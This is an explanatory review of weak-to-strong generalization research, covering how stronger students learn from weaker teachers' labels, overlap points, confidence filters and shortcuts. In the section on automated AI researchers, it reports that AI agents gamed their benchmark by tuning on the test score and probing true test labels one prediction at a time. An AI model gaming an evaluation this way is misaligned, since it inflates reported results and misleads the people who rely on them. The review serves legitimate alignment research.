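In distillation, the teacher is usually the more capable model. But if nobody can label the hard questions, the only teacher available may be weaker than its student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case with language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

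1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on true labels.
2. Have the teacher label new examples. Some of these weak labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They summarize the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

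In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of a stronger network that had been pretrained on images without labels. It scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher's score and the student's best, a PGR of 42%. A student built on a weaker pretrained network scored 60.7% and 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. Its PGR was higher even though it was less accurate, because true labels took it only 7.1 points above the teacher.

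On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%, and even very weak teachers gave a PGR above 20%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. For predicting which of several chatbot replies people preferred, the PGR was only about 10%.

How much a student outperforms its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak teacher's, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In another test, the teacher was a classifier that used only some of the numbers in a model's internal representation of a question, while the student used all of them. This student could reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and barely improved on the teacher.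 When the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into the text of each question, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

A teacher that has learned only easy data does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones, so its mistakes aren't random. This can happen in two ways. A large teacher may have trained only on easy examples, all correctly labeled. It has the capacity to handle hard examples, so it may still label them well if what it learned carries over. A small teacher may have trained on examples of every difficulty but learned only the easy patterns. Its labels for the hard examples may then be no better than guesses, and training it longer won't help.

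### A teacher trained on the easiest digits

Maliar (2019), in *How Machine (Deep) Learning Helps Us Understand Human Learning*, used small networks to model how people learn from teachers, and tested a teacher that had trained only on easy examples. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits in images of 20 by 20 pixels. Maliar trained one network on 3,500 images, ranked the images by that network's loss, and trained the teacher on the 500 with the lowest loss. The network used to choose the easy images was fully trained rather than weakly trained.

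The student then trained on 500 other images, learning to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the digits 0 to 9 for each image. A second student trained on the correct labels for the same images and learned more. When the teacher had trained on 500 random images instead, the student that matched the teacher's probabilities learned more, provided that the teacher's training included a penalty on large weights. Both teachers had trained on the same number of images, so the choice of images made the difference.

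A teacher trained on the 500 hardest images also did worse than the correct labels, so the problem may be that the sample was unrepresentative rather than easy. Increasing the penalty on large weights, which pushes a network toward broad trends, worsened the results because the teacher learned the trends of an unusual sample. When Maliar instead trained the student on the easiest images and the teacher on typical ones, the teacher's probabilities were more useful than the correct labels.

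The experiment is too small to show much about modern models. Each network had about 10,000 parameters, and the student reached only about 70% accuracy in the main experiment. Teacher and student were also the same size and had no pretraining, so the student had no advantage that might have let it overcome the teacher's mistakes.

### Graders trained on easier mathematics problems

A teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, suspected that grading would carry over to harder problems better than solving would, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They used the MATH competition problems, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The solvers and graders were Llemma models with 7 or 34 billion parameters, all trained only on the easy problems.

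An outcome grader estimates whether the final answer is right, and a process grader estimates whether each step is right. The researchers used the grades to score each solution, then took a weighted vote, which picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Suppose a solver writes five solutions to a problem. Three give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, and two give 15 and score 0.5 each. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.0 to 0.6.

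The weighted vote beat the majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones, even though the grader had never trained on a hard problem. With a weighted vote over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% across all five levels. Models of that size fine-tuned on easy problems had scored at most 46.0% with a majority vote over 256 solutions.

Choosing the solution with the highest score worked less well than the weighted vote. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the grader sometimes gives its highest scores for something other than correctness. If so, the grader has learned some superficial signs of a good solution along with the useful ones, and a vote over many solutions reduces the influence of the superficial ones.

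The researchers also used the grader to train the 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning. On easy problems, the solver could earn rewards for correct final answers, but on hard problems the grader was the only source of reward. The table gives accuracy for two sets of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Training of the solver | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
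| PRM800K: fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| then reinforcement on easy problems, no grader | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| or reinforcement on all problems, with grader | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath: fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| then reinforcement on easy problems, no grader | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| or reinforcement on all problems, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

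The last result, 34.0%, beat the previous best for this kind of training, 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all levels. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems. Accuracy on the test's hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is only three more correct answers out of about 260. Compared with reinforcement on easy problems alone, the grader added two correct answers on the hard problems in each set, which could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the best version of each solver by its accuracy on problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the result. The voting experiments are therefore better evidence that graders generalize.

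In a test on programming problems, the grader trained only on introductory ones. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program without a grader, and 10.7% when the grader picked the best of its 16 programs. Of 100 competition problems, the model solved one without the grader and three with it.

A later test supports the voting results. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), a single model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to grade solutions. Its grades remained useful on MATH², a set of much harder problems that each combine two skills from MATH. They also helped on graduate-level physics questions, where a weighted vote over 512 solutions beat the baseline's accuracy by more than 10%. Kordi and colleagues found that training on easy questions helps little with much harder ones, but they tested models that answer questions,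 and the same limit may not apply to graders.

### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

A teacher that is too small can't learn the hard patterns, so its student has to learn them from something else. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that the student learns them from examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern, which it calls overlap points. It divides a dataset into overlap points, examples with only an easy pattern, and examples with only a hard one. The overlap density is the share of overlap points in the dataset.

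Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. The easy pattern is a plain opinion word such as "wonderful" or "dreadful". The hard pattern is a description that implies an opinion, such as "I checked the time every ten minutes". The teacher recognizes only the opinion words. It correctly labels 95% of the reviews that contain them and guesses on the others.

| Reviews (invented figures) | Number | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
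|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion words only | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Both patterns | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Description only | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 815 | 185 |

The teacher's accuracy is 81.5%. Of the 600 reviews with a telling description, 435 have the correct label, so the labels contain evidence of what the descriptions mean. All of this evidence comes from the 300 overlap points, the reviews with both patterns, because the teacher's right and wrong guesses on the other 300 cancel out. If the overlap points had contained only opinion words, the teacher would have been just as accurate, but the student could have learned nothing about descriptions from its labels.

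Suppose the student learns the descriptions well enough to get 90% of the description-only reviews right and matches the teacher on the rest. Its accuracy is then 93.5%. If the ceiling is 95%, the PGR is 12/13.5, or 89%.

With two possible labels, the student's error rate on the hard-only examples follows from three quantities:

error = ε + d − 2εr

Here ε is the teacher's error rate on these examples, d is the share on which student and teacher disagree, and r is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. In the example, the teacher gets 150 of the 300 description-only reviews wrong. If the student corrects 135 of these mistakes and makes 15 new ones, then ε and d are both 0.5, r is 0.9, and the student's error rate is 10%.

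Shin and colleagues prove, in the simplest form of their main theorem, that r is at least c times the student's rate of agreement with the teacher on the overlap points that the teacher labeled correctly. The number c measures how many of the mislabeled hard examples have close neighbors among those overlap points. The theorem also requires the student to give neighboring examples the same label. It shows how the student can correct the teacher if the data have this structure, but it doesn't prove that real data do.

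Another difficulty is that the student could fit the teacher's labels on the overlap points using the easy pattern alone. It may still learn the hard pattern, because training strengthens every feature that helps predict the label, as in Chatterjee and Zielinski's arithmetic. But the student in Burns and colleagues' experiment mostly copied its teacher, although it could use more features. Overlap points seem to let a student learn the hard pattern without forcing it to.

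The argument also depends on the easy pattern being a legitimate part of the task. Suppose instead that it is a shortcut that gives the right answer on 240 of the 300 overlap points. The labels on those 240 still support the hard pattern, but the teacher labels the other 60 wrongly, and those labels contradict it. A student would therefore fit all 300 labels by following the shortcut but only 240 by following the hard pattern.

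### Finding the overlap points

Nobody knows in advance which examples contain both patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate this from the teacher's confidence and the examples' internal representations:

1. Record the teacher's confidence in the label it predicts for each example. Use a statistical test for an abrupt change to set a cutoff, and treat the examples below it as hard-only.
2. Compare each remaining example with all the hard-only ones, by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the products. Keep the largest result, ignoring its sign.
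3. Set a second cutoff in the same way. Examples above it count as overlap points and those below it as easy-only.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the easy pattern and one for the hard pattern. A hard-only example is (0, 2), an overlap point is (3, 2) and an easy-only example is (3, 0). The overlap point's dot product with the hard-only example is 3·0 + 2·2 = 4, while the easy-only example's is 0. The teacher is equally confident about the overlap point and the easy-only example, so a filter that keeps only confident labels would keep both.

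The researchers tested the idea on 19 text datasets, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The estimated overlap density varied widely between datasets. Of 5,000 Amazon product reviews, about 3,850 were overlap points, 410 were hard-only and 740 were easy-only. Of 5,000 sentence pairs from PAWS, only about 660 were overlap points, while 2,530 were hard-only.

They then trained students on sets of equal size with different shares of overlap points. The students' accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets the student came close to its ceiling, and on others it roughly matched the teacher. It did worse than the teacher where there were few overlap points or the procedure identified them poorly. However, the overlap points replaced some hard-only examples, whose labels are often wrong. Adding overlap points therefore also made the labels more accurate,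 which could account for part of the gain.

A simulation distinguishes between the two explanations. The researchers kept the numbers of overlap points and hard-only examples fixed and added easy-only examples, most of which had correct labels. The student's accuracy on hard-only examples didn't improve. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were too unreliable.

Too many easy-only examples could even do harm. In another simulation, Shin and colleagues deliberately mixed some into the set of supposed overlap points. A few made little difference, but when they made up 30% or more of the set, the student relied too heavily on the easy features and its accuracy fell substantially. The easy features here were valid, so a student can rely too much on an easy pattern even when it isn't a shortcut.

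The method can also help decide where to collect data. Given one source with an overlap density of 90% and another with 10%, an algorithm sampled from both, estimated their densities and gradually favored the one with the higher density. On some datasets, including the Amazon reviews, but not all, this gave a more accurate student than sampling at random.

### A student that already knows the hard pattern

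*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a different account, in which the student learned the hard pattern during pretraining. The paper's example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language. The student already has the reasoning and learns the vocabulary from the teacher.

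In their model, an input x is a long list of random numbers, and the correct output is

y = f(z₁) + g(z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ measure how far x extends in two directions, one easy and one hard. For instance, f(z₁) could be z₁ and g(z₂) could be z₂² − 1. The first training step moves a network's weights roughly along the average of y·x. In the easy direction, this average is the mean of z₁·z₁, which is 1. In the hard direction, it is the mean of (z₂² − 1)·z₂, which is 0 because positive and negative values of z₂ cancel out. A teacher that starts from random weights therefore picks up the easy direction and misses the hard one.

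The student's weights already point partly along the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that one training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy direction and leaves the hard one in place. They also remark that too much training on these labels can make the student forget the hard direction. They don't prove this, but it is plausible because the labels contain almost no trace of that direction and a perfect copy of the teacher wouldn't use it. The theorem covers only the directions that the student's weights contain after one step, not the student's accuracy.

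If this account is right, the student learns none of the hard pattern from the weak labels, and a student without suitable pretraining would gain nothing from this mechanism. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the easy direction is useful. If the teacher had learned a shortcut in that direction, the same training step would pass it on to the student.

A student can also outperform its teacher without knowing any pattern that the teacher lacks. In a simpler part of the analysis, both models are linear and trained with a penalty on large weights. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of its label noise times the number of features, divided by the number of examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a variance of 1, this is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is lower, it fits some of the noise, and a student with a well-chosen penalty can smooth the noise out. If the teacher's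 penalty is 0.25 or higher, no student of this type can beat it unless pretraining has given the student better features. A positive PGR therefore does not prove that the student has learned or used a hard pattern.

### How much data, and when to stop

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows the student through many training steps. As in Shin and colleagues' account, the student learns the hard pattern from examples that contain both patterns. Each artificial image has three patches in random order, two with patterns that indicate the class and one with noise. The hard pattern has two versions that are exact opposites, such as a light stripe on a dark background and a dark stripe on a light one, and both indicate the same class.

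The teacher is a linear model that scores each patch and adds up the scores. If it gives one version of the hard pattern a positive score, it has to give the other an equally negative one, so it is right half the time on images with only hard patterns. The student is a two-layer network that can learn a separate filter for each version. In the simulations, 40% of images had only easy patterns, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. A teacher that learned the easy patterns perfectly would be right on the 70% of images that contain them and on half of the other 30%, for an accuracy of 85%. The actual teacher scored 85.1%.

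When data are scarce, the student fits all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, mainly by memorizing the noise patches. Whether this does any harm depends on the quantity

n·p²·s⁴ / (σ⁴·d)

where n is the number of images, p is the share with both patterns, s is the strength of the hard pattern, σ is the strength of the noise and d is the number of values in a patch. If this quantity is large enough, the student also learns the hard pattern, and its error rate on new images is close to zero. If it is too small, the error rate stays above a fixed fraction of the share of hard-only images. Because p is squared, doubling the share of images with both patterns helps as much as having four times as many images.

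In the simulations, this quantity is about 0.5 with 75 images and 13.5 with 2,000. The student fitted the teacher's labels in both cases. It was about as accurate as the teacher with 75 images and more accurate than the teacher with 2,000.

When data are abundant, the student learns both patterns before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student predicts the true label of every training image, including those that the teacher mislabeled, and is almost always right on new images. In a simulation with 20,000 images, the student reached nearly perfect test accuracy while it still disagreed with the teacher on many training images. As training continued, it agreed with the teacher more often and its test accuracy fell, a decline that the proof doesn't cover.

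The film reviews show why it could happen. With the logarithmic loss, each review pushes the model toward its given label with a force of 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that label. At the start, p is 0.5 for every review. Of the 600 reviews with a telling description, 435 push the model toward the correct reading and 165 push it away, so the net force is 270 × 0.5 = 135 in the right direction. Later, the student may be 0.95 confident in the correct labels and 0.05 confident in the wrong ones. The correct labels then push with a total force of about 22 and the wrong ones with about 157, so the net force is 135 in the wrong direction.

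Oh and colleagues also ran a test on modified MNIST digits. They put two digits in each image, surrounded by noise, and made the digits 4 to 9 very faint to serve as the hard pattern. The models had to tell whether the digits were even or odd. The table shows averages of five runs.

| Images for the student | Teacher | Student | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
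| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train for a long time. But the standard deviation of the students' accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

Language models can also overtrain on weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that students began to fit the teacher's mistakes in less than one epoch, and that stopping at the best moment improved accuracy considerably. But they needed true labels to find that moment, which are missing when the teacher is weak.

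Stopping early may also help less when the teacher relies on a shortcut. In Oh and colleagues' theory, the easy pattern never indicates the wrong class, so the teacher's mistakes are mostly guesses that follow no simple rule. The student therefore takes a while to fit them. Mistakes caused by a shortcut, however, all follow the same rule. Burns and colleagues created such mistakes by flipping the labels of the longest questions in a dataset, and students fitted them much faster than an ordinary weak teacher's mistakes.

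## Training a stronger student on confident labels

Besides stopping early, a researcher can limit the harm from a weak teacher's mistakes by training the student only on the labels the teacher is confident about, or by starting with those. Unlike the filter in the cat-and-dog experiment, this requires no true labels. But a confidence filter tends to remove the hard examples, and the student will face similar ones later.

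### Learning about examples that the teacher leaves out

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can outperform its teacher. In pseudolabel correction, the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on the examples the teacher labeled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples the teacher left unlabeled because it had no rule for them or wasn't confident enough.

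Lang and colleagues' main example uses film reviews and a crude teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if the word "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on these two words. It would then fit every label, including the wrong ones, and have to guess on the unlabeled reviews. Lang and colleagues instead used a student that applies a simple classifier to representations from a pretrained language model, which place sentences with similar meanings close together.

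The proposed explanation for why this works relies on paraphrases. Suppose "the acting is incredible" has a label and its paraphrase "the acting is superb" doesn't. If the student gives paraphrases the same label, getting the unlabeled sentence wrong means also getting the labeled one wrong, which would raise its training loss.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. As in Shin and colleagues' theorem, the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects is at least c times the share of the correctly labeled reviews that it gets right, where c depends on the data. For negative reviews, the teacher had an error rate of 11% and the measured c was 0.85, and the student disagreed with the teacher on 12%. These figures imply that the student was right on at least 97% of the correctly labeled reviews, and therefore on at least 82% of the mislabeled ones. By the formula from the film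 reviews in the previous section, its error rate is then at most

0.11 + 0.12 − 2 · 0.11 · 0.82 = 0.05

The actual error rate was 4% in the worst of five runs. For positive reviews, c was only about 0.5, and the student's error rate was slightly higher than the teacher's (35% compared with 33%).

For the unlabeled reviews, the ideal case is that their paraphrases are spread evenly over the correctly and incorrectly labeled reviews. If the teacher's error rate is α and the student gets a share e of the unlabeled reviews wrong, it will then disagree with the teacher on a share

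d = e·(1 − α) + (1 − e)·α

of the labeled ones. With α = 10% and d = 14%, e is 5%. A student that disagrees with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong would make no mistakes on the unlabeled reviews. Real data fall short of this ideal. In the experiment, the student's worst error rates on unlabeled reviews were 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

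The argument fails if no labeled example closely resembles the excluded ones. Suppose most horror films get bad reviews, and the teacher is confident only about the negative ones, so the filter removes every positive review of a horror film. A student that has learned "horror means negative" will then fit all the remaining labels. Paraphrasing doesn't expose the mistake, because a paraphrase of a positive horror review is another positive horror review, and none of those have labels. Coverage expansion therefore depends on the filter keeping at least a few counterexamples.

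### When the filter becomes too strict

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, varied the strictness of a confidence filter on mathematics problems. The teacher solved each problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of solutions that gave the most common answer. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as teacher and a 70-billion-parameter one as student, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%. The PGR rose from 7% to 99%, which makes the gain look larger than it was, because only 5.6 percentage points separated the teacher from the ceiling.

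A stricter filter leaves problems that are easier and more accurately labeled. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the problems fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 with the strictest one, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. In another test, with two DeepSeek models and the harder MATH problems, the student scored 20.0% when the filter required 30% of the solutions to agree, 17.6% at 40%, and 16.8% at 50%, compared with a ceiling of 20.1%.

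Shi and colleagues had the newly trained student solve the discarded problems and kept the answers on which its solutions agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on these answers and the original confident labels, which raised accuracy from 16.8% to as much as 20.5%. The hard problems were useful only when their labels were fairly reliable. In the GSM8K experiment, adding the new answers without filtering them left accuracy the same or lowered it by up to 1.2 points.

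It is hard to tell from this whether a student gains because the selected examples are easier or because their labels are more accurate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the two effects in their chess experiment. Their trained filter, which judges whether a label is likely to be correct, mostly chose easy puzzles, so they also trained students on random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the filter's choices but about as many wrong labels as an ordinary random sample.

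| Student (parameters) | Random puzzles | Random, but as easy as the filter's | Chosen by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The filter must therefore have helped the larger students for some reason other than difficulty, probably in large part because the labels it kept were more accurate.

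### Methods found by AI researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, a task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

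Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23, so keeping only the confident labels recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The agents' best method reached 0.97. Two of the agents' other methods use the teacher's confidence in nearly opposite ways.

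The agents called one of these the MDL curriculum, after minimum description length, the idea behind Marty and colleagues' analysis of shortcuts. It treats the labels that the teacher is confident about as the part of the data with the clearest structure:

1. Train the student for two epochs on the half of the examples with the highest teacher confidence.
2. Continue training the same student for three epochs on all the examples, at half the learning rate.

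In both steps, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of only its top choice, so an uncertain label trains the student to make an uncertain prediction. The lower learning rate in the second step is meant to preserve what the student learned in the first. This method had a PGR of 0.68.

The gain may come from the extra weight the schedule gives confident labels rather than from the order of training. If each pass over an example counts in proportion to the learning rate, a confident example gets a total weight of 2 + 3 · 0.5 = 3.5, more than twice the 1.5 that any other example gets. Wen and colleagues don't report a test that applies the same weights without the two phases.

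### Why the other method prefers a confidence of 0.89

The second method, which the agents named overlap density after Shin and colleagues' idea, keeps half of the examples and discards the rest. It scores each example by four signals:

- how well a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the student's internal representation, after training on other examples
- the share of the example's nearest neighbors that have the same label from the teacher
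- how close those neighbors are, so that typical examples score higher than isolated ones
- how near the teacher's confidence is to a moderate target

The method puts the four signals on a common scale, adds them up with weights, and keeps the top-scoring half of the examples while balancing the two classes. The student then trains on the teacher's labels for those examples. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.75.

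The target for the fourth signal comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the teacher gives one of two answers a probability p, the entropy is

H = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

A label's entropy is highest when its confidence is 0.5, where it equals log 2, or 0.693. The agents set the target at half of this, 0.347, so the preferred confidence is about 0.89. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the label's entropy and the target. A label with a confidence of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.056, and it loses as many points as one with a confidence of about 0.67.

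The reason, according to a comment in the method's pseudocode, is that too much confidence suggests a shortcut and too little suggests noise. This explanation fits the example of the watermarked horses, but the study doesn't test it. Half the maximum entropy is a rule of thumb, and Wen and colleagues don't report how the method performs without the fourth signal. The first two signals could favor a shortcut. If the teacher tends to prefer the longer reply and the student's representation encodes length, the teacher's labels will be easy to predict from that representation and similar among neighbors.

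The agents also found a method, with a PGR of 0.62, that doesn't use the teacher's confidence. It measures how much the loss on each example falls during a trial run, then softens the labels of the 40% of examples where the loss falls least, which are meant to be the noisy ones. But an example that the student already predicts correctly starts with a low loss that can't fall much, so the method would also soften the labels of some very easy examples.

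### Scores that the agents could check

All of these scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. In extreme cases, they trained models from many random starts, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. They also worked out some true test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues don't say which methods benefited from this, so the difference between 0.68 and 0.75 is poor evidence that moderate confidence is a better guide than high confidence.

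The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new data, checking solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code. Neither the curriculum nor the four-signal filter uses those predictions, so the researchers probably didn't test either one on new data.

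A method with a PGR of 0.78 also failed to carry over to a much larger model. It estimates when the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the student's own judgments. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used too simple a method to get the large model's judgments. In a later study of other problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), methods found by AI agents did carry over to a new benchmark and a much larger model.

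### A teacher that has seen too few counterexamples

*Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) looked at confident labels when the shortcut is known. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, most water birds are photographed in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The minority group is the birds on mismatched backgrounds, which are counterexamples to the shortcut. Let η_l be the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, η_u its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student, and η_t its share of the test data.

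They derived the errors of both models for linear regression. The result is simplest when the student has plenty of data and encodes the background in a way that is unrelated to the teacher's encoding. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

teacher's error = p + M·(η_t − η_l)²

student's error = 1 + M·(η_u − η_l)²

where p is one more than the number of background features in the teacher's representation, and M measures how far apart the two groups lie in that representation.

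The squares appear for the same reason that a fitted line is most reliable at the center of its data. A teacher trained mostly on typical birds learns little about birds on the wrong background, so its labels get worse as the share of those birds in the data it labels grows. The student averages over the labels it receives, so if its data have the same mix as the teacher's, most of the teacher's background-related errors cancel out.

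Suppose p = 2, M = 20, the test set is balanced, and 5% of the teacher's training images are counterexamples. The teacher's error is then 6.05. A student's error is 1 if its data also have 5% counterexamples, but 5.05 if its data are balanced. A student can even do worse than its teacher. If the teacher's data have 40% counterexamples and the student's have 10%, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. Under the formula, a student that encodes the background exactly as its teacher does has all of the teacher's background-related error, whatever data the student trains on.

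Balancing the student's data to fight a shortcut usually makes the student worse here, unless the teacher's training data are balanced too. Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of pretrained networks, training only the final layer of each network. When the teacher was trained on skewed data, students whose own data were equally skewed outperformed it on average. This improvement shrank in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and network pair as the student's data became balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, having more counterexamples to the shortcut in the student's data increased the improvement in 36 of 40 combinations.

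### Retraining on what the student is sure of

Their remedy first trains a student on all of the teacher's labels. It then selects the images on which this student is most confident and retrains the student on the teacher's labels for those images. The retraining uses generalized cross-entropy, here to reduce the effect of wrong labels rather than to exaggerate a shortcut. The method doesn't require knowing which images are counterexamples.

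The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary training on weak labels, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy would count as 10%. The second number in each cell is for the group with the lowest accuracy, which ImageNet-9 doesn't define. BFFHQ has photographs of faces in which age and gender are correlated, BG-COCO has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object on matching or random backgrounds.

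| Dataset | Skewed data for teacher, balanced for student | Balanced data for teacher, skewed for student |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% / 32.2% | 6.3% / 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% / 3.6% | 5.5% / 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% / 3.7% | 10.5% / 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | 12.2% |

Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations. When the teacher's data were skewed, selecting images with confident labels mattered more than using the special loss. Retraining on all the images lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while using the ordinary loss lowered it by at most 1.0 point.

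As in the earlier sections, the confident examples here were the ones that a shortcut solved, even though these results seem to contradict those sections. In a 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues show that with a skewed teacher and balanced student data, the student's most confident images came almost entirely from the majority group. The filter therefore removed the counterexamples, yet accuracy on the worst group improved.

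The teacher mislabeled many of the counterexamples. Suppose the student has 1,000 bird photographs, and half of them show the bird against its usual background. The teacher relies heavily on the background, so it labels 95% of these correctly but only 40% of the others.

| Photographs (invented figures) | Number | Label matches the bird | Label matches the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 500 | 475 | 475 |
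| Unusual background | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 675 | 775 |

In the full set, the background predicts the teacher's labels better than the bird does, so a student trained on those labels learns the shortcut. If the filter keeps only the first row, the background and the bird predict the labels equally well. Training then no longer favors the background, and the student may already have learned to recognize birds in pretraining.

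A confidence filter can thus help against a shortcut when the teacher follows it and mislabels the counterexamples, but it can do harm when the counterexamples are labeled correctly, as with the watermarked horses. This explanation doesn't cover the case where the teacher's data are balanced and the student's are skewed. Liu and colleagues suggest that images the teacher labels confidently generally show all the relevant features clearly, so the student doesn't learn to rely on just one, but they don't test this separately.

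The method also needs information that might be missing in practice. Liu and colleagues chose the share of images to keep by trying several values, up to 60% when the teacher's data were skewed and the student's were balanced. A researcher who doesn't know which data are skewed couldn't set that limit. When Liu and colleagues needed images to compare settings, they took them from the balanced test data, which a project with only weak labels wouldn't have.

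### Tests in which filtering didn't help

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several kinds of selection on ordinary language tasks and found no consistent benefit. Its teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and its student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. Plain training on weak labels gave a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for improvement.

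To test filtering, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the teacher's labels from the student's internal representation, then removed the 10% of examples on which a classifier disagreed most strongly with the teacher. Students trained on the remaining data generally did worse than students trained on everything, though not on every dataset. Replacing all the teacher's labels with the classifiers' predictions also worked poorly.

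They also tried training only on examples the student was still unsure about, the opposite of a confidence filter. At each step, the loss skipped any example where the student's probability was further from 0.5 than a cutoff set from the median confidence of the teacher's labels. This was not convincingly better than ordinary training. A method from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant.

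Two of the signals in the agents' overlap density method closely resemble EleutherAI's filters, but the agents kept only half of the data, while EleutherAI kept 90%. The agents could also adjust their method to the test score on one dataset, while EleutherAI mostly used the same settings on all 21. There may also have been less to gain in EleutherAI's experiments. Its researchers suggest that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. On the preference data, by contrast, the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand left more than three quarters of the gap open.

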